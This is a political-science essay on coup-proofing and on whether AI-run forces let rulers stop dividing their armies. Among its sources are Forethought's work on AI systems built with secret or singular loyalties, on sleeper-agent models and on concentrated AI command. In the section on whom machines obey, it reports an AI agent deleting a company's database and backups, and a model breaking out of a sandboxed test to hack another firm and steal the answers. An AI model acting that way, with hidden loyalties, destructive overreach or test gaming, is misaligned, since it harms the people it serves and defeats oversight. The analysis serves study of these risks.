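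If Greitens is right, the five-unit example understates the danger to civilians. But clumsy violence can also provoke larger protests. In the same roundtable, Risa Brooks points to Dara'a in Syria, where security forces brutalized several teenagers over anti-government graffiti in March 2011, which helped start a national uprising.

### Who fired in 2011

Brooks also notes that police used force against protesters across the Arab uprisings of 2011, while armies responded in different ways.

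| Country | Who used force | What the army did | Its relationship with the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Mainly police | Did not defend President Ben Ali | Small, poorly funded and kept away from power |
| Egypt | Mainly police | Took over the streets but did not clear the crowds, then removed President Mubarak | Large, with its own businesses and privileges |
| Bahrain | Police and army, with Saudi troops in support | Obeyed the king | Mostly Sunni, like the royal family, in a country with a Shia majority |
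| Syria | Police, intelligence agencies and army | Trusted units fired, while many conscripts deserted | Officers from President Assad's Alawite community held key commands |

Michael Makara's 2013 article links soldiers' choices in the Arab uprisings to how their rulers had coup-proofed them. In her reply to the reviewers, Greitens cites it as evidence that tactics such as payoffs work less well than fragmentation and exclusivity. Fragmentation and exclusivity often occur together, as they did in Syria, but the other three countries help to separate their effects.

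Bahrain's army, national guard and interior ministry were separate organizations, but members of the royal family led all three. The three forces had little of the rivalry that Greitens describes, but they still obeyed orders to repress protesters. Most of their men were Sunnis who could expect to lose their positions if a mainly Shia movement took power. Tunisia and Egypt had large police forces outside the army's command, and these fired on protesters. This division gave both presidents a force willing to repress, but the police could not defeat the crowds, and neither army would suppress the protests.

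Shared identity or interests with the ruler therefore seem to explain the armies' choices better than division does. Egypt is further evidence, because its army later behaved differently. In July 2013, days after the generals overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, soldiers and police killed more than fifty of his supporters outside a Republican Guard building. The forces were organized much as they had been in 2011, but the army was now protecting a government it had installed, against a movement it regarded as an enemy.

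Another explanation is that armies with regular rules for promotion and discipline abandoned their rulers, while armies built on personal ties stayed loyal. Makara (2016), in *Rethinking military behavior during the Arab Spring*, argues that this explanation does not fully show how such rules lead soldiers to defect. An army with regular promotions might refuse to shoot because its officers respect the law or, as in Paine's model, because they expect to keep their jobs under the next government.

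In a survey of Tunisian officers reported by Good Authority, those who were dissatisfied with their political influence were more supportive of defection. This suggests that a ruler who protects himself by favouring the police may give the army less reason to save him.

Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, finds a similar pattern more widely, with security forces more likely to defect during an uprising if the ruler has used a broad set of coup-proofing measures. This seems to contradict the prediction that division makes repression easier, but the result covers many measures together, so it can't show the effect of division alone. Rulers may also use more of these measures when they already distrust their soldiers, who would be more likely to defect anyway.

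### Asking soldiers in Algeria

Researchers usually have to infer soldiers' motives from what an army did, but in Algeria they could ask soldiers while protests were under way. The army had violently put down riots in 1988 and fought a civil war in the 1990s, but it never fired on the mass protests that began in February 2019. Grewal recounts in *Why Algeria's army abandoned Bouteflika* that the army's chief of staff sided with the protesters on 2 April, and President Abdelaziz Bouteflika resigned hours later.

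For *Algeria's Uprising*, Grewal, Kilavuz and Kubinec (2019) surveyed more than 9,000 Algerians online about the protests and their goals, including 1,700 who said they were in the military. About 80 percent of the lower ranks supported the protests, compared with only 60 percent of senior officers, according to Brookings' *Surveying protesters and the military amid Algeria's uprising*. But Grewal and his co-authors found that even junior officers and soldiers thought the army should referee politics and opposed investigations into its abuses in the 1990s.

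Grewal's *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* (2023) uses a larger sample of 2,235 people who said they were current or former military personnel. Grewal attributes the army's restraint partly to the protesters, who stayed peaceful and made friendly contact with soldiers. Soldiers had also come to see the repression of the 1990s as a mistake.

These results are valuable because so few armies let anyone question their soldiers, but the sample may not represent the army. Grewal recruited people through Facebook advertisements, and soldiers who liked the protests may have been more willing to answer. Others may have lied in case their superiors were watching. The survey began on 1 April 2019, one day before the chief of staff changed sides, so nearly everyone answered after the army's leaders had abandoned Bouteflika. A soldier could then support the president's removal without disagreeing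 with his commander. Soldiers who supported the protests might also still have obeyed an order to shoot at protesters, because refusing would have been much more dangerous than supporting the protests.

Even if soldiers answered honestly, a survey of the whole army could not show whether the ruler had a unit willing to repress the protests. Suppose 20 percent of soldiers oppose the protests and the army has five equal units. If those soldiers are spread evenly, 80 percent of each unit supports the protesters. If they all serve in the same unit, the ruler has one unit entirely on his side. The survey result would be 20 percent either way. A ruler who recruits one guard unit from his own clan and fills the rest of the army with conscripts is deliberately concentrating his supporters in that unit.

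*Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance* reports an experiment conducted during the same protests, in which Algerians reminded that their army was largely conscripted expected less repression and were more willing to say they would protest. The experiment measured civilians' beliefs, so it doesn't show whether conscripts are more reluctant to shoot. Egypt's riot police were also mostly conscripts, and they fought protesters for days in January 2011.

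### Generals who help a president seize power

A president can use soldiers against an elected parliament as well as against a crowd. In July 2021 Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, froze parliament and dismissed the prime minister, and soldiers kept members of parliament out of the building. The same army had stood aside in 2011 rather than save a dictator, but that did not mean it would defend democracy against an elected president.

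Grewal argues that weak, apolitical militaries are more likely to support self-coups, while powerful, politicized ones are more likely to stage their own coups. A president can win over a neglected army with small favors. Before his self-coup, Saied made a military doctor health minister, put the army in charge of much of the Covid-19 response and gave top officers ranks that few had held before. Good Authority's earlier article predicted that future Tunisian presidents would be unable to rely on the army for repression, but it also said a strongman might try to win the army over by serving its interests, which is close to what Grewal thinks Saied did.

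Officers may also obey because they believe professional soldiers should stay out of politics. One Tunisian general told Grewal that to say "'no, this is unconstitutional' would have been intervention into the political arena". Soldiers who have learned to obey lawful orders therefore need a way to recognize an unlawful one, especially if the president says the constitution allows it.

Militaries refused to support self-coups in Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001, and Peru and Brazil in 2022. Grewal notes that the Guatemalan, Indonesian and Brazilian militaries had a more political past, so their officers were less reluctant to refuse a president. This carries a risk for democracies, because officers willing to judge a president's orders may also be willing to remove a president whose policies they dislike. Outside pressure can also matter. Grewal cites reports that American pressure was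 decisive in persuading Brazil's generals not to help President Jair Bolsonaro stay in power after he lost the 2022 election. After Saied's self-coup, by contrast, the United States cut military aid only gradually and by half.

Brazil also shows that one willing service may not be enough. The commanders of the army and air force later testified that they had rejected Bolsonaro's plans, and that the navy's commander had offered his troops. Bolsonaro could not count on holding the country with the navy alone while the much larger army opposed him. In Tunisia, by contrast, Saied needed only enough soldiers to close one building, because the other forces did not resist and many people welcomed his move.

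### When one willing unit is enough

The prediction that a ruler needs only one willing unit therefore holds best when the task is small. A few men can abduct and kill a dissident at night without most of the army knowing. Marcos's rival security units did this for years. Clearing the centre of a capital takes many more soldiers, and they can see the people they are ordered to shoot.

A ruler may still get round a refusal. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The leadership replaced him and brought in forces from several regions. On the night of 3 June, soldiers of the 38th, under other officers, shot their way towards Tiananmen Square. Xu's refusal had not spread far enough to stop the operation.

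In Manila in February 1986, refusal to repress spread among the troops. Marcos's defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and the constabulary chief, Fidel Ramos, turned against him and took refuge in a military camp, where huge crowds gathered to protect them. A marine general, Artemio Tadiar, had orders to drive his tanks through the people outside. Nuns knelt in front of the tanks, the former head of Tadiar's military academy urged him not to kill "classmates and fellow alumni", and the wives of officers he knew begged him to stop. Tadiar withdrew, and by that evening, according to Greitens, Ramos estimated that 60 percent of the troops had joined him or promised to refuse orders to fire.

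Marcos had divided his forces thoroughly, but most of their commanders had attended the same academy. He distrusted those ties and promoted officers from university training programmes to offset them. During the crisis, old classmates in different forces could still call each other. Each refusal also made the next one safer, because Marcos looked less likely to survive and punish it. If every refusal in the five-unit example halved the next unit's chance of obeying, the ruler's chance of finding a willing unit would fall from 92 percent to 60 percent.

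Refusal can also begin inside a favoured force. The police were Tunisian President Ben Ali's main defence, but on 14 January 2011 Samir Tarhouni, the head of a police anti-terrorism unit, detained relatives of Ben Ali at Tunis airport without orders and persuaded other special units to join him. Ben Ali, who also faced the army's refusal to help, flew out of the country that day.

In Syria, soldiers who wanted to refuse found it much harder to act together. Intelligence officers watched the troops, and soldiers reported that comrades who would not fire were shot. Thousands deserted, but mostly alone or in small groups. Assad kept many unreliable units in their barracks and relied on the ones he trusted. The desertions weakened his army over the following years, but in 2011 they could not stop the trusted units from firing.

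## Arguments and early evidence on whether AI forces remove the need to divide

Rulers divide their forces because any soldier might join a plot and any unit might refuse to shoot. A machine that always obeyed the ruler would do neither. A ruler with enough of these machines could put them under one command, let them train together and stop worrying about officers meeting in private. Replacing soldiers with machines would bring rulers closer to this than using software to watch soldiers, who would still hold the guns.

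### The case that rulers could stop dividing

*Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, makes an early version of the argument. It starts from the idea that leaders stay in power by rewarding the people whose support they need. A leader who could automate repression would need fewer police, militiamen and mercenaries, and so would have fewer people to reward. Machines that wouldn't try to seize power would need only electricity and repairs, whereas the officers in Sudduth's model have to be paid not to seize it.

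In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry most about singular loyalty, where an AI system is built to obey one person or small group above law and institutions. A ruler has to keep earning soldiers' loyalty, but a developer could build it into a machine. Someone who commanded enough of these machines could stage a coup without winning over any soldiers, and could later replace the human allies who had helped.

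The three authors don't think AI systems will be this obedient by default, because many people will press for systems that follow the law. They fear that singular loyalty could arise through ordinary decisions. In one of their scenarios, a country hurries to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power, and nobody has to be planning a coup at that point. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to command the robots. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out his illegal orders.

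Forethought uses "coup" more broadly than Powell and Thyne do, including cases where leaders seize unlawful powers while already in office. Many of these would be self-coups, where singular loyalty seems especially dangerous because the leader needs soldiers who obey without asking whether the order is lawful. President Saied of Tunisia needed only enough soldiers to close the parliament building. A few dozen robots could do that without any general having to decide whether the constitution allowed it.

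In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern without assuming that anybody wants to seize power. They argue that governments serve their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and officials, and that this incentive will fade as AI takes over the work. They say two checks on government would also weaken: the security forces' power to overthrow it and their members' discretion to refuse orders. An army might buy robots simply because they fight better or cost less, and both checks would disappear as a side effect.

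Coup-proofing has always been an attempt to remove the first check, and dividing the forces often weakens the second too, as the five-unit example showed. Singularly loyal machines would remove both without the problems that division causes. The ruler would have no resentful army, no rival force like Sudan's RSF to fight a civil war against it, and no reason to stop units from working together. The loyalty-competence trade-off would also disappear, since a capable machine would be no more likely to betray him than a less capable one.

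An elected government might also be glad to lose the first check, but losing the second would be dangerous. After Bolsonaro lost Brazil's 2022 election, the refusal of the army and air force commanders helped stop him from staying in power. Kulveit and colleagues write that it is hard to see how much societies rely on this kind of check "because we have never seen its absence". Their prediction is hard to test for the same reason, since no government has yet ruled without needing large numbers of people to enforce its orders.

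The argument also depends on technology that did not exist when Forethought published its report in April 2025. The report says singular loyalty becomes a serious danger only when AI is far more capable than it was then and armies and governments use it in important jobs. AI software could become that capable well before factories produce enough robots to put it to work in those jobs.

### Whom the machines obey

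Perfect obedience is a strong assumption, and even a machine that follows an order may defeat the order's purpose. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Essays*, describes an AI agent that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company in April 2026 and deleted the company's database and all its backups. In July, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test inside an isolated system, and the model broke out onto the internet and hacked into another company to steal the answers. A robot guard ordered to let nobody into the palace might shut out troops coming to rescue the president.

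Forethought, which explains how AI could give a ruler a perfectly loyal army, also warns that a developer could build secret loyalties into military AI. Such systems could pass every test and then act for the developer once an army had deployed them. Researchers have already demonstrated this on a small scale with "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goal until they have a chance to act on it. A ruler could therefore never be sure that his AI forces were loyal to him, which is partly why Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier.

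After the 1960 coup attempt, Haile Selassie brought in outsiders to dilute the disloyal officials he could not identify. A ruler who suspects his robots of a hidden loyalty can't dilute it by adding more robots from the same developer. He could have experts inspect the software, which he can't do with an officer's mind, but he would then have to trust the experts.

A machine with no hidden loyalty still needs some way to recognize its master, such as a password, a secure radio channel or a voice. Anyone who captures that can give the orders. Luttwak pointed out that clerks and soldiers often obey whoever gives orders through the usual channel. A machine might obey without the hesitation that some of them show.

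Russian television offers a small example of how automation could help plotters. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the state network RT, has said that some of its presenters don't exist, and was pleased that they need no salary. Gunitsky (2026) adds in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that they also won't run onto the evening news with an anti-war sign, as the editor Marina Ovsyannikova did in March 2022. The Ethiopian plotters of 1960 had to make the crown prince read out their statement, but an artificial presenter would read one for anyone who controlled the software. A ruler who replaces staff to avoid embarrassment therefore also loses people who might refuse to announce his overthrow.

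Loyalty to one man also creates a problem when he falls ill or dies. When Hafez al-Assad was sick in 1983, his officers had to decide whether to follow his brother. Robots programmed to obey only Assad would have had no commander if he had died. If he had programmed them to obey an heir after his death, the heir would have known that Assad's death would give him command of the whole army.

### Digital praetorians

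Gunitsky, a political scientist, wrote an essay summarizing his October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article with Schneier. They accept that AI could let a ruler do without many unreliable subordinates, but argue that he would come to depend on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the AI systems. These engineers are a much smaller group, and the ruler understands their work less and usually can't judge whether they are doing it properly. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, which once sold the Roman throne.

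Digital praetorians, the engineers who run the ruler's security systems, would have power because they decide what the ruler sees. They choose which threats the system flags and could change that without anyone in the palace noticing. Gunitsky imagines a future version of Prigozhin's march on Moscow in which the engineers make a deal with the rebel. Alerts arrive a few hours late, camera feeds fail at critical moments, and the ruler doesn't know where the rebel column is. A delay of a few hours may be enough for a coup to succeed. Quinlivan made the same point about human security services.

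Engineers may be less reliable than a presidential guard because of the commitment problem. De Bruin argues that a guard resists a coup largely because it expects the new rulers to break it up. New rulers would need the engineers, since hardly anyone else would know how to run the surveillance system and the robots. The engineers could therefore believe a plotter who promised to keep them on, and they would have little reason to take risks for the old ruler. The ruler could give them a reason by choosing engineers whom any successor would want to punish, such as his relatives, but few rulers have enough relatives who are good engineers.

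Gunitsky's evidence that regimes already feel this dependence comes from Russia. When IT specialists began to leave the country after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government let tech workers defer conscription, subsidized their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. Gunitsky's explanation is that a regime can't know in advance which few engineers it will need, so it has to keep them all. This may be true, but Russia also needed programmers for its banks, factories and weapons, and would probably have tried to keep them even if it had no AI.

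The comparison with Rome has limits too. Praetorian guardsmen had swords and stood near the emperor, while engineers have no weapons of their own. A ruler can also lock engineers in a compound, make two of them approve every change, or hold their relatives hostage. Nobody has yet documented a case in which engineers used an AI system to help overthrow a ruler. But the closest human equivalent is an unwatched security chief, and Nazim Kzar nearly overthrew the Iraqi government from that position in 1973.

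The argument also depends on AI systems continuing to need engineers. A prominent AI researcher told Gunitsky that the systems would soon run themselves. If so, the digital praetorians would be a temporary problem, although someone would still have to decide what the last human-built system was loyal to. Forethought describes how the head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation would then pass that loyalty on to the next. The ruler would have to worry about one executive instead of a few dozen engineers, and because that executive would not need to recruit anyone, the ruler's spies would have no recruitment conversations to overhear.

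### Guards rented from abroad

Most autocracies can't build advanced AI themselves. Gunitsky points out that they will have to rent it, so the AI that guards their rulers will be foreign. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the prime minister has announced that AI agents will take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the country's huge new data centre in Abu Dhabi.

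In June 2026 rulers saw how a foreign government's decision could cut off an AI model they depended on. Three days after Anthropic released a model called Fable, the American government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using it. Schneier recounts that the company could not tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone. The controls lasted until 30 June. A ruler whose palace security relied on Fable would have gone without it for more than two weeks because of a decision in Washington that had nothing to do with him.

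Gunitsky adds that rulers have long hired foreign guards. Byzantine emperors recruited the Varangian Guard from northern Europe. In 2011 the crown prince of Abu Dhabi paid the company of Erik Prince, an American security contractor, about half a billion dollars to raise a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. Foreign soldiers are useful because they have no relatives among the protesters, no friends in the local army and little chance of ruling the country themselves. A foreign AI company has these advantages to a greater degree, since its staff may never visit the capital.

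If foreign backers change their minds, a battalion takes days to leave and other soldiers can see it going, whereas a company can switch off its service immediately, or its government can make it do so. The company would probably not choose the next ruler, but it could choose when the current one was defenceless, and plotters who knew the date in advance could time a coup for it.

Rulers can reduce this risk by running a model on their own computers. Some developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish models that anyone can download and that no supplier can switch off from abroad. Some tasks, such as recognizing faces at the palace gate, don't require the best model available. But the ruler then depends on local engineers to run the system, and they could turn on him just as a foreign supplier could. He also still needs chips, spare parts and usually robots from other countries,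 though a shortage would weaken his forces over months rather than on the night of a coup.

### Watching people without replacing them

Rulers have made much more progress with surveillance than with robots. Eleven African governments have together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, according to a study reported by Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026). The head of Russia's Investigative Committee says AI lets his staff search terabytes of video for suspects, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. Rulers mostly use these systems to watch the public, but they can also use them to watch the people who work for them.

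China tried this with a system called Zero Trust. According to Gunitsky, it compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, and Gunitsky thinks this was probably because it worked too well.

The case shows that software can catch people whom human inspectors had missed, and that those people may be able to get the software removed. Military officers would be in a better position to object than county officials, because officers have troops. But Zero Trust looked for corruption. Evidence of corruption gives a ruler an excuse to dismiss people, as in Xi's purges, but it doesn't identify who is a threat to him.

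Looking for plotters directly is harder because there are so few of them. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) consider a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a population in which one person in ten thousand is a real threat. In a city of a million people, it would catch 99 of the 100 real threats but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a hundred would be dangerous. Human investigators would fall behind if they checked every alert, but without those checks the police would arrest thousands of innocent people and give them a grievance.

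Armies are an easier target, though Anastasopoulos and Lian don't discuss them. If 10 of an army's 10,000 officers were plotting, the same system would flag about 110 officers, and about one in eleven would be a real plotter. The security service could question 110 people in a week, and a ruthless ruler might dismiss them all. But plotters would soon learn to leave their phones at home, and the system would then miss most of them. The false alarms could also be dangerous. In Capozza's model, officers who expect a purge strike first, so a loyal colonel who learned that the software had flagged him might start seeking allies for a coup.

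Surveillance could still weaken one of the two checks that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians can't see everything they do. AI lets leaders combine records once kept in separate systems and identify disloyal officials in large numbers. Much of the refusal that protects civilians is quiet, as when a police officer "fails to find" a suspect or a driver takes the wrong road. If software detected such refusals, some people who now resist quietly would have to choose between obeying and refusing openly, and many would obey.

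Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, replies that "seeing is not enforcing". A ruler who knows who is organizing a protest still needs people to stop it, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran is good evidence for this. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions protested in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and that the death toll may have passed 30,000. Even with the cameras, Iran's rulers still needed men who would shoot, and some of those men were foreigners with no ties to the crowd.

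However, software can do some of the enforcing itself. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly stopped bank customers from travelling to a protest by turning their Covid health codes red. No soldier had to confront anyone, because station attendants were already turning away people with red codes every day. A government can block a train ticket or freeze a bank account in much the same way. Lian's point holds best once a crowd has gathered, because a red code can't make people leave a square.

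Surveillance therefore resembles the political officers that Matthews studied, who seemed good at stopping plots before they began but much less useful once troops were moving. A ruler with excellent surveillance might need fewer rival intelligence agencies, but he would still want a second armed force near the palace in case the software missed a plot.

### What armies have automated so far

The best-known military machines that act partly on their own are aircraft. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, often called drone wingmen, to fly beside piloted fighters. Two prototypes first flew in 2025. People still give them their missions, load their weapons and repair them. A wingman could bomb a column of rebel tanks, but it can't search a ministry, arrest a general or hold a radio station. Counterweights have nearly always been ground forces because aircraft can't do these jobs.

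Ground robots matter more for coups. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with remotely operated ground robots and small drones, and sent no infantry. Such an attack keeps soldiers out of danger, but each operator can still refuse to fire. A capital city would be harder than a battlefield in some ways. Robots have to cope with stairs, locked doors and crowds, their batteries run down, and plotters can jam their radio links. Robots that acted without a radio link would avoid jamming, but the ruler could not stop them if they did something wrong.

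So far, automation has reduced the number of people a task needs, but not to zero. This could change coup-proofing a good deal long before robots can replace soldiers completely, because rulers have trouble finding enough people they trust. Saddam Hussein's tribe had about 3,000 men of military age, enough for two of the 13 battalions in the Special Republican Guard. If machines had let each man do the work of six or seven, his tribe could in theory have filled the whole force.

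AI forces would help plotters too. If each person a plotter approaches has a one-in-twenty chance of reporting him, a plot that needs 60 people will stay secret only about 5 percent of the time, while one that needs 10 will do so about 60 percent of the time. If machines let 10 people do the work of 60, the ruler would lose much of the protection that Quinlivan saw in forcing plotters to recruit, unless the ruler kept those 10 people from working together.

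The five-unit example shows how the benefits and dangers change as a ruler automates more of the army. Each human unit still has a 0.4 chance of obeying an order to shoot and a 0.3 chance of joining a plot. At least three units must obey for the order to be carried out, and at least four must join for the plot to succeed. In the second and third columns, the automated units always obey the ruler. In the last column, a single team of engineers controls all the automated units and is as likely to join a plot as any human unit.

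| Automated units, out of five | Order to shoot succeeds | Plot succeeds if the machines are loyal to the ruler | Plot succeeds if one team controls the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 52% | 0.8% | 3% |
| 2 | 78% | 0% | 6% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| 4 or 5 | 100% | 0% | 30% |

Automating two units is enough to raise the chance that a large crackdown goes ahead from about one in three to nearly four in five, so civilians lose protection while most of the army is still human. The ruler's own safety depends on who controls the machines. If they are truly loyal to him, this plot no longer threatens him once he has automated two units. If one team controls them, each unit he automates after the first makes him less safe, until he is as exposed as a ruler whose whole army acts together.

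These figures are invented, and a ruler would try to make his engineers more reliable than his colonels. Automating all five units would make him safer than having five independent human units only if the chance of the engineers betraying him was below about 3 percent. A small, well-paid team under constant watch might be that reliable in ordinary times. But Niger's presidential guard must also have seemed very reliable before it detained the president.

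## Whether AI forces can be divided so that they fail independently

A ruler who doesn't trust one team of engineers could hire several, and run the palace guard on one company's AI, the army on another's and the police on a third's. But machines are harder to separate than soldiers, because two robot battalions may run copies of the same software and so have the same flaws.

### What separate units can share

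A country might have an army, a national guard, a presidential guard and a militarized police force, all automated and equal in size. Its effective number of forces is 4. If three companies supply the AI, with shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent, the same formula gives an effective number of suppliers of only about 1.9. The effective number of update channels is 1 if one server sends out all the software updates, and the effective number of commanders is 1 if one person can give orders to all four forces.

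Each count applies to a different danger. A flaw in the largest supplier's AI would affect 70 percent of the machines, and a false update could reach all of them. Plotters can choose which weakness to attack, so the lowest count is a better guide to the ruler's safety than the highest.

A second supplier makes a force more reliable only if it can do the job without the first. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through a platform made by another company, Palantir. If a command needs both products, a fault at either company can stop its work. If each product were unavailable one day in a hundred, the combination would be unavailable on about two days in a hundred.

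Shared AI can also undermine the division of forces when humans still hold all the weapons. In one of Forethought's scenarios, several AI advisers are on the market, but most officers use the same one because it is the best. Plotters hack it and have it tell everybody at once that the coup has wide support and has already succeeded. The plotters would be using the tactic Singh calls "making a fact", but through an AI adviser instead of a radio station. This might work better than a broadcast, because officers would hear the claim from a source they consult every day. If they knew that their colleagues used the same adviser, each would also expect the others to have heard it.

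Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, describe a problem they call algorithmic monoculture. When commanders all rely on the same models, they lose the differences in judgement that would let one of them notice what the models missed.

### Several suppliers, and how alike their systems are

Forethought proposes developing military AI using systems from several independent AI projects, mainly to protect against secret loyalties. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its product. With one supplier, there is a 5 percent chance that the whole force is compromised. With five independent suppliers, each providing a fifth of the force, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 23 percent, but the chance that three or more are, and with them most of the force, falls to about one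 in 860. This trade-off is worthwhile for the ruler only if the loyal machines would fight the disloyal ones, in which case the country might face a war like Sudan's.

The calculation also assumes that the suppliers' products fail independently. Software engineers made a similar assumption decades ago. They hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams each write a version of the same program and letting the versions vote, so that the correct versions would outvote a faulty one.

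In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 versions of a small anti-missile program (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities wrote the versions without discussing the work with one another. Over a million tests, six versions never failed and the rest were right more than 99 percent of the time. But versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, their answers were very similar.

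In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They obtained 48 working programs from five coding systems. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115. Among pairs of programs from different coding systems where both failed at least once, more than half of the pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical error, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

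Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two better ones can easily outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake when at least two of the three programs are wrong on the same input.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, but only 24 percent when one model wrote all five. Changing the instructions made almost no difference. This suggests that a ruler could not create independent units by telling copies of one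 model to behave as rivals.

Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a program had to handle. If the same is true of military AI, the failures of separate systems would overlap most in unfamiliar situations, and a coup would be unfamiliar to most of them.

It is less clear whether better models fail in more similar ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Armies want accurate models, so they could buy the ones most likely to fail together. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger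 models had more distinctive failures. Both findings could be right, because Kim and Garg's study compared which wrong answers models chose, while Nogueira's compared which tests their programs failed. Neither study tested military systems.

A buyer could at least measure how different the models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the answers of 38 models in pairs. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together, so this roughly measures how alike two models are. The most different pairs shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. An army could use such a test to choose suppliers, though even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance.

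All these studies measure unintentional errors. A hidden loyalty is deliberate, and two rival companies would have little reason to build in the same one, though they might still pass one on unknowingly. Forethought warns that if one AI project got far ahead, its AI might design most military systems and reuse the same software in many of them. An army could then buy from five contractors whose products were all designed by the same AI, and a hacker who found a few weaknesses could get into most of those products.

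### One commander above all the machines

Even fully independent suppliers would not protect a country if one person could order all their machines to act. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026, Forethought) explains how automation could lead to this without anybody planning it.

In a human army, officers at each level break an order such as "take and hold this island" into smaller orders, down to the steering of a particular ship. They are supposed to obey, but they can question an order, carry it out slowly or, if it is clearly illegal, refuse. Torges argues that this limited independence keeps a corrupt order from the top from spreading through the whole force.

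Automation removes this protection from the bottom up. When one pilot directs several drones, the drones replace human wingmen who could have refused orders. Later, a lead drone might receive the order to suppress the air defences in an area, and it would direct the other drones itself. The lowest human in the chain of command would then be one level higher. If this continued, the only human left would be at the top.

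The danger grows well before that point, because it depends on how few people control a decisive share of the force. In a hypothetical army of five brigades, each with five battalions of five companies, the top commander wants to stage a coup with three of the brigades. Each commander below has a 90 percent chance of obeying the illegal order, and automated units always obey the level above.

| What the army has automated | Human commanders who must go along | Chance that they all do |
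|---|---|---|
| Nothing at company level or above | 93 | 0.006% |
| Company command | 18 | 15% |
| Company and battalion command | 3 | 73% |
| Everything below the top | 0 | 100% |

The officers are equally obedient in every row. The coup becomes easier only because fewer of them are left to refuse.

The first row makes human armies look safer than they are. Singh found that officers watch one another, so the 93 commanders don't decide independently. Most coups also need much less than three-fifths of an army. Torges goes too far in claiming that no single illegal order can cause a catastrophe in today's militaries, since the presidential guard overthrew Niger's president. But the general point still holds, because if a few units are enough for a coup, automation has to replace even fewer people before one commander can stage it alone.

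Torges names three groups that could exploit such a concentration of control: foreign hackers, insiders planning a coup, and AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Torges draws the article's safeguards from those used for nuclear weapons, which also give a few people control of enormous force.

| Safeguard | How it works | Whom it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Machines check, for example by cryptography, that an order is genuine | Impostors and hackers |
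| Containment | No unit or officer can reach too much of the force, and the systems do not all share one weakness | Hackers, disloyal subordinates and faulty machines |
| Soundness of command | More than one party must approve the use of force, or machines refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality | The commander |

A commander has good reason to want integrity and containment, because both protect his control. But soundness limits how he can use that control, and others usually need his agreement to introduce it.

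Control of nuclear weapons follows the same pattern. The United States requires two officers to launch a missile and puts coded locks on its bombs, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the party leader, has the authority to launch.

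Containment is close to what coup-proofing rulers already do. Saddam Hussein split his forces so that no general could control many of them, while he kept control of them all. An autocrat with AI forces could do the same and add strong encryption. His machines would then be safe from hackers and generals, and no soldier could refuse his orders. For his subjects, having two of Torges's safeguards without the third could be worse than having none, because it would remove most ways of ousting him.

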